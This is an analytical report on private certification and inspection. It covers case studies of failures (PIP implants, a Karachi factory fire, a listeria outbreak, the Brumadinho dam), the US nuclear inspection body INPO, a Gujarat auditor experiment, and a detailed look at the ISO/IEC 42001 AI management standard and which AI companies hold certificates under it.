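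The Court of Justice also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. French courts disagreed with one another. AP reported in October 2018 that France's highest court had overturned a 2015 ruling that favoured TÜV Rheinland, in a case involving about 1,700 women. In 2021, the court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the company to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. Three months later, a Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by some 2,700 women, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). The company maintained that others were to blame.

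TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that French appeals courts reached very different conclusions in 2021. The highest court issued two further rulings in 2024. The outcome, according to Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, is that a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. A French court sentenced PIP's founder and several former managers to jail for fraud, but so many women pursued PIP's certifier because PIP itself was bankrupt.

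The European Union's 2017 medical device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. In a July 2026 press release, *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband warned that a planned reform would largely abolish them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband criticised it for missing a chance to improve patient safety. TÜV-Verband represents companies that sell these inspections, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. But the PIP case strongly supports its position, because a manufacturer that knows the date of a visit can prepare the factory for it.

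### Ali Enterprises and the locked exits

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German retailer KiK. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification body, certified it to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers child labour, pay, hours, and health and safety. RINA relied on an audit by a local firm.

About three weeks later, on 11 September, fire spread through the building. More than 250 workers died, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. These hazards were easier to see than PIP's silicone. The factory could have unlocked its doors for the auditors, but it could hardly have hidden the bars. An auditor would have had a good chance of finding the problem by trying every exit during a normal shift, but not by reading the evacuation plan and fire-drill records.

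In 2020, a Pakistani court concluded that arsonists had started the fire and sentenced two men to death. The arson does not excuse the fact that people could not leave the factory. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. Four survivors and relatives also sued KiK in Dortmund, where the court dismissed their claim in 2019 because it came too late under Pakistani law. Mediation in Italy over a separate complaint against RINA ended in 2020 without an agreement.

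### Jensen Farms and the high score

Jensen Farms grew cantaloupes in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor from a subcontractor of PrimusLabs, a food safety company, spent about four hours at its packing shed and rated it "superior", with 96 points out of 100. Within days, people who had eaten the farm's melons began to fall ill with listeriosis, a bacterial infection especially dangerous to older people and pregnant women. The outbreak killed 33 people.

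The farm had recently started washing its melons on second-hand equipment built for potatoes, without adding a disinfectant to the water. Federal inspectors later found *Listeria* on the equipment. The audit did not require a test for bacteria, and the auditor had not done one.

Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives found that the auditor had noted the missing disinfectant, yet the farm still received its high score. The scoring system gave the fault too little weight. When a score adds up many items, points for clean toilets and tidy paperwork can offset a fatal fault.

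The farm's owners, the brothers Eric and Ryan Jensen, pleaded guilty to federal misdemeanours. In January 2014 a judge sentenced each to five years' probation, including six months of home detention. Victims' families also sued PrimusLabs.

### Brumadinho and the narrow margin

The dam near Brumadinho held back waste from an iron ore mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Brazilian law required regular declarations that such dams were stable. TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, signed two for this dam in 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the wave of mud killed 270 people, many of them Vale workers at lunch in a canteen below the dam.

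A panel of experts concluded that the waste in the dam had liquefied, suddenly losing its strength and flowing like a liquid. TÜV SÜD's engineers knew about this danger. They had calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for liquefaction. This factor is the dam's strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Emails revealed after the collapse show that the engineers felt pressure from Vale to sign.

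The panel attributed the sudden failure to slow movement inside the dam and to strength lost as heavy rain soaked in. The engineers' calculation could easily miss such changes because it assessed strength at a single moment. But a margin of 9 per cent left little room for error of any kind, and the immediate fault was the decision to declare the dam stable on that figure.

In January 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD. Vale agreed in February 2021 to pay the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities 37.7 billion reais, or about $7 billion, for the damage.

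### Why four disasters give no failure rate

All four cases are included here because they ended badly, so they can't show that certificates are useless. A small fire that hurts nobody at a certified factory rarely gets a report. Organisations around the world hold about a million ISO 9001 certificates alone, but dividing four disasters by a million would be just as misleading, because it would count every certified site without a famous disaster as a success.

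Calculating a failure rate requires a complete list of certified sites, a count of the serious accidents at them, and the same figures for comparable uncertified sites. If certification halved the yearly risk of a fatal factory fire from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, about five fatal fires a year would still occur among 50,000 certified factories. Each would look like proof that certification had failed, even though certification would have prevented about five others a year.

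The cases are more useful for showing how inspections go wrong. At PIP, auditors followed the quality system for a decade while the manufacturer used a different material. Inspecting the physical hazard is not enough either. The auditor at Jensen Farms noticed the missing disinfectant and the engineers at Brumadinho calculated the danger, but both sites were still approved. Those inspections needed a rule that a single serious finding must stop the approval, and someone willing to apply it to a paying client.

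The studies of injuries cannot show how well certificates prevent disasters either, because disasters are too rare. If 1,300 workplaces each had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster in any year without certification, researchers would expect about 1.3 disasters among them in ten years. If certification halved the risk, they would expect about 0.65, and they could not distinguish that difference from chance.

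## Two attempts to make private inspectors stricter: US nuclear plants and Gujarat factories

American nuclear utilities set up a private inspection body in 1979, after equipment failures and a poor emergency response led to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The utilities understood that an accident at one plant would hurt all of them, which is why Joseph Rees's book about the inspection body is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

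Every company with authority to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since the institute began, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Members fund it through annual dues based on how many sites and reactors they own. A utility therefore cannot replace INPO with a more lenient inspector, as the client of an ordinary certification body can.

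### Inspection by working engineers

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In 2007 a typical team had 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities. They reviewed maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and training, and watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, according to the 2026 national report on nuclear safety by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

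Someone who runs similar equipment every day is more likely than a general auditor to notice when a crew is working around a faulty valve. But inspectors from the same industry may share its blind spots, and they may hesitate to criticise a plant whose staff could later inspect their own.

INPO judges plants against standards that it writes with the industry and that often exceed federal requirements. After each evaluation, it rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). The next team checks whether the plant has corrected the problems in the last report.

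The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives of other utilities can still put pressure on a weak performer. For their annual workshop in 1983, INPO gave the chief executives indicators for each station, including an overall assessment. It now presents the rating privately to the head of the utility at the end of each visit. If a company does not respond, INPO can approach the company's board or have the company appear before INPO's own board, which in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. They have good reason to want the problem fixed, since an accident would hurt their companies too.

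Insurance adds to the pressure. The utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, may read INPO's reports and look for problems that could make a plant harder to insure. A company that INPO suspended would also have trouble getting insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a company. Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the threat was enough or INPO was reluctant to carry it out.

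Sanctions on training are easier to see. A separate board accredits plants' training programmes, and utilities may hold no more than two of its five seats. In 2006 it renewed the accreditation of 148 of 160 programmes and put the other 12, at two stations, on six months' probation. Both stations made improvements and kept their accreditation.

The NRC inspects plants for compliance with federal rules and can fine them. If INPO learns of a violation that the law requires a utility to report, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it. The NRC also accepts the training accreditation as a way to meet its training requirements.

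### Better plants, with several possible causes

INPO's figures show a large improvement after 1980:

| Measure | 1980 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of potential output available, median plant | 63% | About 90% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, median plant | 7.3 | 0 |
| Workplace injuries per 200,000 hours worked, whole industry | 2.1 | About 0.2 |

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The federal government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants replaced worn equipment such as steam generators. Competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to keep their plants running. INPO declined to take credit for the improvement, though it was proud of its contribution.

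The median rate of automatic shutdowns had fallen to 1.2 by 1990, before competition reached most electricity markets, so INPO and the NRC are more plausible causes of that improvement than competition. Most of the increase in available output came after 1990, when competition may have mattered more.

Two of these measures are also medians across plants, so they would look the same if one plant were in serious trouble. Available output is partly a commercial measure, so a plant that postpones a crack inspection requiring a shutdown will score better on it for a while, even if the cracks are growing.

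### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel and to inspect the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. Its owner, FirstEnergy, found cracks in three of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. Reactor water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks. When workers cleared away the deposits around one nozzle, they found that the acid had eaten a cavity in the lid.

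The corrosion had gone through nearly seven inches of steel and left only a stainless steel liner, 3/16 of an inch thick in places, according to *Davis-Besse Images* by NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group. NIRS adds that the liner was bulging and cracking. The liner held, but the lid was a vital barrier against a release of radiation.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy saw boric acid on the lid during a 1998 shutdown but blamed a leaking flange. The NRC later concluded that the corrosion was already evident then. According to NIRS, both the company and the NRC had a photograph from April 2000 that showed extensive corrosion. GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified the problem. Its inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion, and the agency had let FirstEnergy delay the shutdown for the inspection.

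INPO's 2007 report describes Davis-Besse as a defining moment for the industry but does not disclose how INPO's inspectors had rated the plant. The report does say that no station had received a 5, the lowest rating, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore cannot have received a 5 between 1998 and 2002, while acid was destroying the lid. If INPO kept to its usual schedule, at least one of its teams visited the plant during those years.

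An NRC task force found that the accident was preventable and that the regulator, the owner and the nuclear industry had failed to follow up relevant experience, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. This criticism probably applies to INPO too, because it ran the industry's system for sharing such experience. Similar corrosion had occurred twice in 1987. INPO had made detailed review visits for steam generators since 1996 but did not start equivalent visits for boric acid corrosion until 2003.

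INPO then told every station to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own attitude to safety and resolve any unexplained conditions, and its teams checked what each station had done. But the heaviest penalties came from the government. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. The plant did not restart until 2004.

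The company's engineers at Davis-Besse saw the deposits but, despite their expertise, accepted a harmless explanation without checking the metal underneath. A flange was probably leaking as well, which made the mistake easier to make. A firm rule against restarting a reactor until someone has removed such deposits and examined the steel would have been more useful than another general review of safety culture.

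### Fewer federal inspections in 2026

Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025. In March 2026 the NRC voted to inspect less. The new programme and other changes, some of them still proposals at the time, would together cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A major engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year.

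The agency justifies this by pointing to the industry's improvement since 2000. Before the vote, Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...* quoted an NRC official who thought inspections of mature programmes produced few findings. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant.

Few findings are a good reason for fewer visits only if inspectors would have noticed a serious problem. At Davis-Besse, inspectors had evidence of one and did not act on it. INPO may now have to detect more problems by itself, with less chance that a federal inspector will catch what its teams miss. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) instructs staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by a target date of December 2028, then consider whether the agency's agreement with INPO needs updating.

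### How Gujarat's factories chose their auditors

INPO's record cannot show what would have happened if each plant had hired its own inspector. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to answering that question, though for polluting factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new audit system, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

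Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a private environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The system had many of the safeguards that certification bodies rely on. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports.

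Audit prices were a sign that these safeguards were not working. Factories in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

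| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Average payment | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None as part of the audit system | A random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the original visit, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

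Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories in the old system. The auditors did not expect these checks, so the results show how they behaved when they thought nobody would repeat their work.

### Honest reports and cleaner factories

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Seventy-three per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. So many readings just below the limit would be very hard to explain by honest measurement.

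Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Few reforms of private inspection have such a large measured effect.

In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories in the new one. The new system therefore did more than attract more honest auditors, and the firms already had the expertise to report accurately under the old one.

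Pollution also fell. When the researchers had the factories surveyed again about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a modest reduction relative to the normal spread of readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the factory or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was below one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at much greater risk of these penalties, and factories slightly over the limit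 had less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

The reform seems to have been worth its cost, though this is much less certain than the change in reporting. Duflo and colleagues put the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they lacked full figures for what factories spent on reducing pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors they checked.

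### How much was due to payment?

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial cannot show what would happen if only the source of payment changed. Each part could easily fail alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still invent the readings or take a bribe from the factory. Repeat measurements might achieve little if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors.

The bonuses began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the new system declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no similar jump in the old system. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped, but the researchers did not choose at random which auditors could earn a bonus, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

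Repeat measurements may also have improved reporting on their own. When a college had recently checked one of an audit firm's factories, the firm reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because it realised that those factories might be checked too. Higher pay alone looks less promising. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

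Other evidence suggests that the source of payment does matter. The same paper describes a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Even so, anyone copying only the central pool should not expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

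### What each system depended on

INPO and the Gujarat trial both stopped companies from choosing their inspectors and paid the inspectors from a common fund. The biggest difference is that Gujarat's inspectors knew someone might repeat their work. The NRC also inspects nuclear plants, but it does not systematically repeat INPO's evaluations and publish how often its findings differ. If outside engineers did this for one evaluation in five, the public would have a much better idea of what INPO misses.

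Such a check would be harder at a nuclear plant, because two teams of experts may honestly disagree about whether managers take safety seriously, while two laboratories should get similar results from the same wastewater. Physical conditions, such as the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, are easier to recheck.

INPO also benefited from conditions that Gujarat lacked. It had only 27 members in 2007, and each stood to lose from an accident at another's plant. A textile factory in Surat loses little when a competitor pollutes a river, and may lose business to that competitor if it pays for cleaner equipment. Peer pressure would probably have achieved little there, so the trial needed a regulator that could impose the new system and cut off a factory's electricity.

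## ISO/IEC 42001: what it requires, how it is audited and who holds it, 2023 to 2026

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like ISO 9001. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, from a clinic with one diagnostic tool to a company that trains large language models. Under the standard, each organisation decides how much risk from its AI is acceptable, so an auditor usually has no equivalent of the legal limit that the pollution auditors in Gujarat could compare their readings with.

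In July 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the December 2023 text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). Every certified organisation must meet clauses 4 to 10. Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk, and the organisation decides which it needs. Annex B gives guidance on each control, but an organisation may carry it out in its own way.

### Clauses 4 to 10

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants a certificate. Under clause 4, it must identify the people with a stake in its AI, such as applicants, employers and regulators, and decide which of their requirements its AI management system will address. It must also determine its own role, such as developer or supplier of the software, and whether climate change is relevant. It must then set the scope of the management system and write it down.

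If the management system covers only part of a larger company, the word "organization" in the standard means that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. A company with 50,000 employees could seek a certificate for one product team, and the duties of top management would then fall to that team's directors instead of the chief executive.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and make sure the management system has the resources it needs. The policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system.

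Clause 6 covers planning, including the assessments of risk and impact. It also requires the company to set AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". Clause 7 requires competent staff who know the AI policy, and control over the documents the management system depends on.

Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and to repeat the assessments at intervals it chooses and when it proposes a significant change. Clause 9 requires it to decide what to measure, conduct internal audits and have top management review the results. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures, such as not reassessing the ranking software after engineers retrained it, and to address their causes.

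### Risk assessment

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. A company must first set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives and assesses how each would affect the company, individuals and society. Where applicable, it also estimates how likely each risk is. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

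Suppose tests show that the software shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates eight percentage points apart. If the company has set its limit at ten points, it can record the risk as acceptable. A competitor with a limit of five points would have to act on the same result. Both could meet the standard's requirement to set criteria and apply them.

The standard restricts the company's choice of limit. The company's method must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and its policy commits it to meeting applicable legal requirements. An auditor could therefore object if the limit ignored discrimination law, or if the company changed it whenever a product failed. But the standard does not supply a figure where the law sets none.

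### Impact assessment

The standard requires an assessment of how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. This is separate from the risk assessment, and partly corrects for how easily a risk assessment can become focused on protecting the company. It covers the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking into account where and how people will use it.

The company might consider how an error in its ranking software could cost qualified applicants interviews. Foreseeable misuse could include an employer rejecting everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications, although the company sells the ranking only as an aid. If many employers used the software, it might shut the same people out of an entire profession, an effect on society that no single employer would notice.

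The company must document the results of its impact assessment and consider them in its risk assessment. It may share them with interested parties where appropriate, but it decides who those parties are and does not have to publish the results. A worrying result does not automatically stop the product's release. The companion standard ISO/IEC 42005 gives more detailed guidance on impact assessments, and the rules for certification bodies require audit teams to be familiar with it.

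### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

Risk treatment means deciding what to do about the risks the assessment identified. The competitor with the five-point limit might retrain its software, require a person to review every rejection, or stop selling the product for some kinds of job. The company then works out which controls it needs to carry out that choice and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It may also need controls that aren't in Annex A.

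The results go into the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the client applies and those it leaves out, with reasons. A company that only uses another supplier's chatbot might leave out controls on designing and developing AI. It can justify this on the grounds that neither its risk assessment nor any outside requirement makes them necessary.

Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The company must then check whether the treatment works and revise it if it does not. This check is valuable because a company that adds human reviewers may find that they approve whatever the software recommends.

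No outsider has to agree that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is normal for a management system standard, and reasonable when the company bears most of the risk. It is harder to defend when the people who might be harmed, such as job applicants, have no say in the decision.

### The 38 controls

Annex A has nine groups of controls and ten objectives. Each group has one objective except the group on the AI life cycle, which has one for managing development and another for the individual stages.

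| Group | Controls | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Documents an AI policy, checks how it fits with other policies, and reviews it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Allocates roles and sets up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computing and people its AI systems use |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Sets up a process, and assesses and records effects on people and society |
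| AI life cycle | 9 | Sets development objectives and processes, then covers specification, design records, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Manages, selects and prepares data, sets quality requirements, and records where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Informs users, lets outsiders report harm, plans how to communicate incidents, and works out what it must report |
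| Use of AI | 3 | Sets processes and objectives for responsible use, and keeps use within the intended purpose |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divides responsibilities, checks suppliers, and considers customers' needs |

Most of these controls require the organisation to define, document or allocate something. A few require a result. For example, the organisation must keep event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and it must ensure that its data meet its quality requirements, although it writes those requirements itself.

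Similarly, under the control on testing, an organisation defines how it will verify and validate an AI system and specifies criteria for using those methods. The control does not list the tests or set a pass mark. That makes sense for a standard that covers both medical imaging and film recommendations, which need very different tests, but it also means two certificates may rest on tests of very different difficulty.

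The guidance in Annex B is sometimes more demanding than the control it explains. Annex A requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. Annex B adds that staff should be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and that the organisation should protect them from reprisals. An organisation may design its own version of a control, so a certified company may not offer its staff anonymity.

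The table below shows what the standard fixes and what it leaves open. Testing and data quality come under Annex A controls, which apply only if the organisation adopts them.

| Matter | What the standard fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written scope | Which activities and products it includes |
| Risk | An assessment of consequences for the organisation, individuals and society | Which risks are acceptable |
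| Objectives | Monitoring of progress | What the objectives are |
| Testing | Documented methods and criteria for using them | Which tests to run and what counts as a pass |
| Data quality | Documented requirements that the data must meet | How good the data must be |
| Repeat assessments | Planned intervals, and whenever it proposes a significant change | How long the intervals are |
| Remaining risk | Approval by designated managers | How much to accept |

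### Who may audit

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard for the certification bodies, in July 2025. This was about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, and certification had already begun. The assessment form from NABCB, the Indian accreditation board, reproduces the rules in ISO/IEC 42006.

An auditor needs a university education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years.

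The rule requires only a year of AI-related work and does not specify what kind, so training models or managing a company's purchases of AI software could count. Other rules partly make up for this. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning, software development, bias and impact assessment, and must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the responsible part of the client's management system. Technical experts may advise the team, but they may not act as auditors and an auditor must accompany them.

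Audit team leaders normally need to have worked on three or more audits against ISO/IEC 42001. During a transition period that can last into 2027, three audits of information security systems may count instead. In 2026, someone who had only audited information security systems could therefore lead an AI audit. This is probably unavoidable with a new standard, because at first no one has experience auditing against it.

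Certification bodies may contract individual auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 audits but may not outsource the audits to another organisation, which is a stricter rule than usual. It would not allow the arrangements used at Ali Enterprises in Karachi, which RINA certified relying on a local firm's audit, or at Jensen Farms, where a subcontractor did the melon inspection.

#### Advice before the audit

Certification bodies may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI or related subjects, but the boundary is not always obvious. They may teach public courses that contain only generic information. During an audit, they may point out an opportunity for improvement if they do not recommend a specific solution. They may not carry out a client's internal audits under another name.

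Before an audit, a certification body may look at a client's documents and procedures only to determine the scope of the audit and whether the client is ready. *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), by Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic and IBM, offers future clients a "gap assessment" before certification. This can stay within the rules if Schellman identifies what is missing and leaves the client to work out how to supply it. But the service resembles the mock surveys that American hospital accreditors sell, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether an assessment had included advice.

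#### Source code, data and labels

Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether any relevant information is too confidential or sensitive for auditors to see. The rules give source code and raw data as examples. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit cannot take place until the client agrees to suitable access.

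A company can therefore earn a certificate without letting auditors see its source code or training data. This need not be a flaw in an audit of management procedures, because an auditor can check without reading the code whether staff carried out and recorded a test. But it would be a serious limitation if a customer believed the auditors had examined the model. The rules do not require the certificate to list the material that the client withheld.

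The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used and make clear that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services. The applicant-ranking company could advertise that it has a certified AI management system, but could not put a mark on the software suggesting that an auditor had found the rankings fair.

Anyone may ask a certification body what a client's certificate covers and whether it is still valid, but the client can have this information restricted in exceptional cases.

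### How long an audit takes

The audit follows the usual two stages. In the first, the auditor generally needs to see the AI policy, objectives and scope, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide for clients by the certification company LRQA. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* reports that this stage typically takes only a day or two.

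ISO/IEC 42006 contains a table for calculating the minimum time. It appears in a draft of JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese edition of the standard. Japan adopted the final version, JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026), on 20 August 2026. The table starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and the client's role. A producer designs and develops AI, a provider supplies products or services that use it, and a user applies it in its own work. These are some of the starting figures, in auditor-days of eight hours:

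| People involved in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 86 to 125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 876 to 1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 8,501 to 10,700 | 28 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

For an AI developer with 1,000 staff, all involved in the AI life cycle, the starting figure is 18.5 days if it only develops models. If it also sells access to them, it has two roles and the starting figure is 24.5 days.

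The certification body then adds time for anything that makes the audit more complicated. ISO/IEC 42006 gives two example methods, and the simpler one adds days for each complication. Suppose the developer works under two sets of AI regulations, has fifteen third-party contracts and uses five controls of its own beyond Annex A. The second set of regulations adds one day. The first five contracts add nothing, and the other ten add 0.1 days each, or one day in total. The five extra controls add half a day. The developer's four AI systems add nothing because they are similar and none is high-risk. The total rises from 24.5 to 27 auditor-days.

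A team of four could complete that in about seven working days, including planning and writing the report. At least 70 per cent of the time, or about 19 auditor-days, should normally go to the audit itself, part of which the team may do remotely. Surveillance audits in each of the next two years should take about a third of the original time, or nine auditor-days. Renewal in the third year should take at least two-thirds of the original time, or 18 auditor-days.

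The result depends heavily on whom the certification body counts. If only 300 of the 1,000 staff were involved in the AI life cycle, the starting figure for a company with several roles would fall from 24.5 days to 20. The Japanese text counts employees and contract staff but excludes external service providers. The standard's rule is a safer guide than Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, which has the same starting figures for groups of up to 175 people but includes third-party vendors in the count. Sensiba advertises help with certification audits.

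Audit time also grows much more slowly than the workforce. A company with several roles and 1,000 people starts with 24.5 audit days, less than four times as many as one with ten people. That is about 12 minutes per person. Auditors of a large developer must therefore rely on samples far more than auditors of a small one, and depend on choosing the right projects to examine.

High-risk systems get somewhat more attention. Each one can add between half a day and two days to the first audit, and the certification body must agree with the client on extra surveillance between the usual visits. For example, the client might supply measurements from its own monitoring, and the certification body could consider another check if they change. This could improve on an annual visit, since a company may change an AI system many times in a year, but it depends on the client measuring the right things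 and reporting them honestly.

### What four companies' certificates cover

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but their public descriptions of it are hard to compare.

| Company | What the company describes as covered | Certification body |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, with no list of products | Schellman |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | No name on its security page |
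| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
| IBM | Granite language models | Schellman |

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier AI companies to obtain one. The announcement does not specify which products, models or activities the auditors examined, but refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but gives no scope.

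Anthropic also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of its certified framework. The certificate is good evidence that Anthropic has procedures for testing its systems. It is weaker evidence that the tests are rigorous, because the company decides how difficult to make them under the standard. Published test results would be better evidence of rigor.

OpenAI makes the broadest claim of the four. Its *Security & privacy* page describes an AI management system that covers its consumer and business products and models, with OpenAI as both producer and provider. But its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July 2026, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. That page lists eight products for business and two for government against other frameworks, mostly for security and privacy.

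The two pages do not contradict each other. The table may leave out a certificate that applies to the company's management of AI as a whole. However, a customer cannot tell from the table whether the certificate covers Codex, OpenAI's assistant for coding and other work. The phrase "products and models" also leaves unclear whether the system covers experimental models that OpenAI uses only internally. The exact scope statement would best settle this, and the certification body should supply it on request.

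Microsoft is more specific about the scope of its certificate, which covers Azure AI Foundry Models, a cloud service that gives customers access to AI models, including OpenAI's, and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. The certificate is evidence of how Microsoft manages Foundry Models, including its suppliers. It does not show how OpenAI trained its models, which OpenAI's own certificate would have to cover.

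IBM's certificate covers the narrowest range of products. It applies to the management system for the Granite language models, according to *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* by Gauthier and Leist, both IBM employees. They report that the process took under three months and ended with no nonconformities.

That result could mean that IBM was well prepared. A narrow scope also makes an audit easier, and the first stage lets a client fix problems before they count as nonconformities. Schellman had worked with IBM on other certifications, so IBM probably knew what its auditors would expect. The auditors may also have missed something. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters most without the audit report or a second inspection, so a clean result is only modest evidence of good management.

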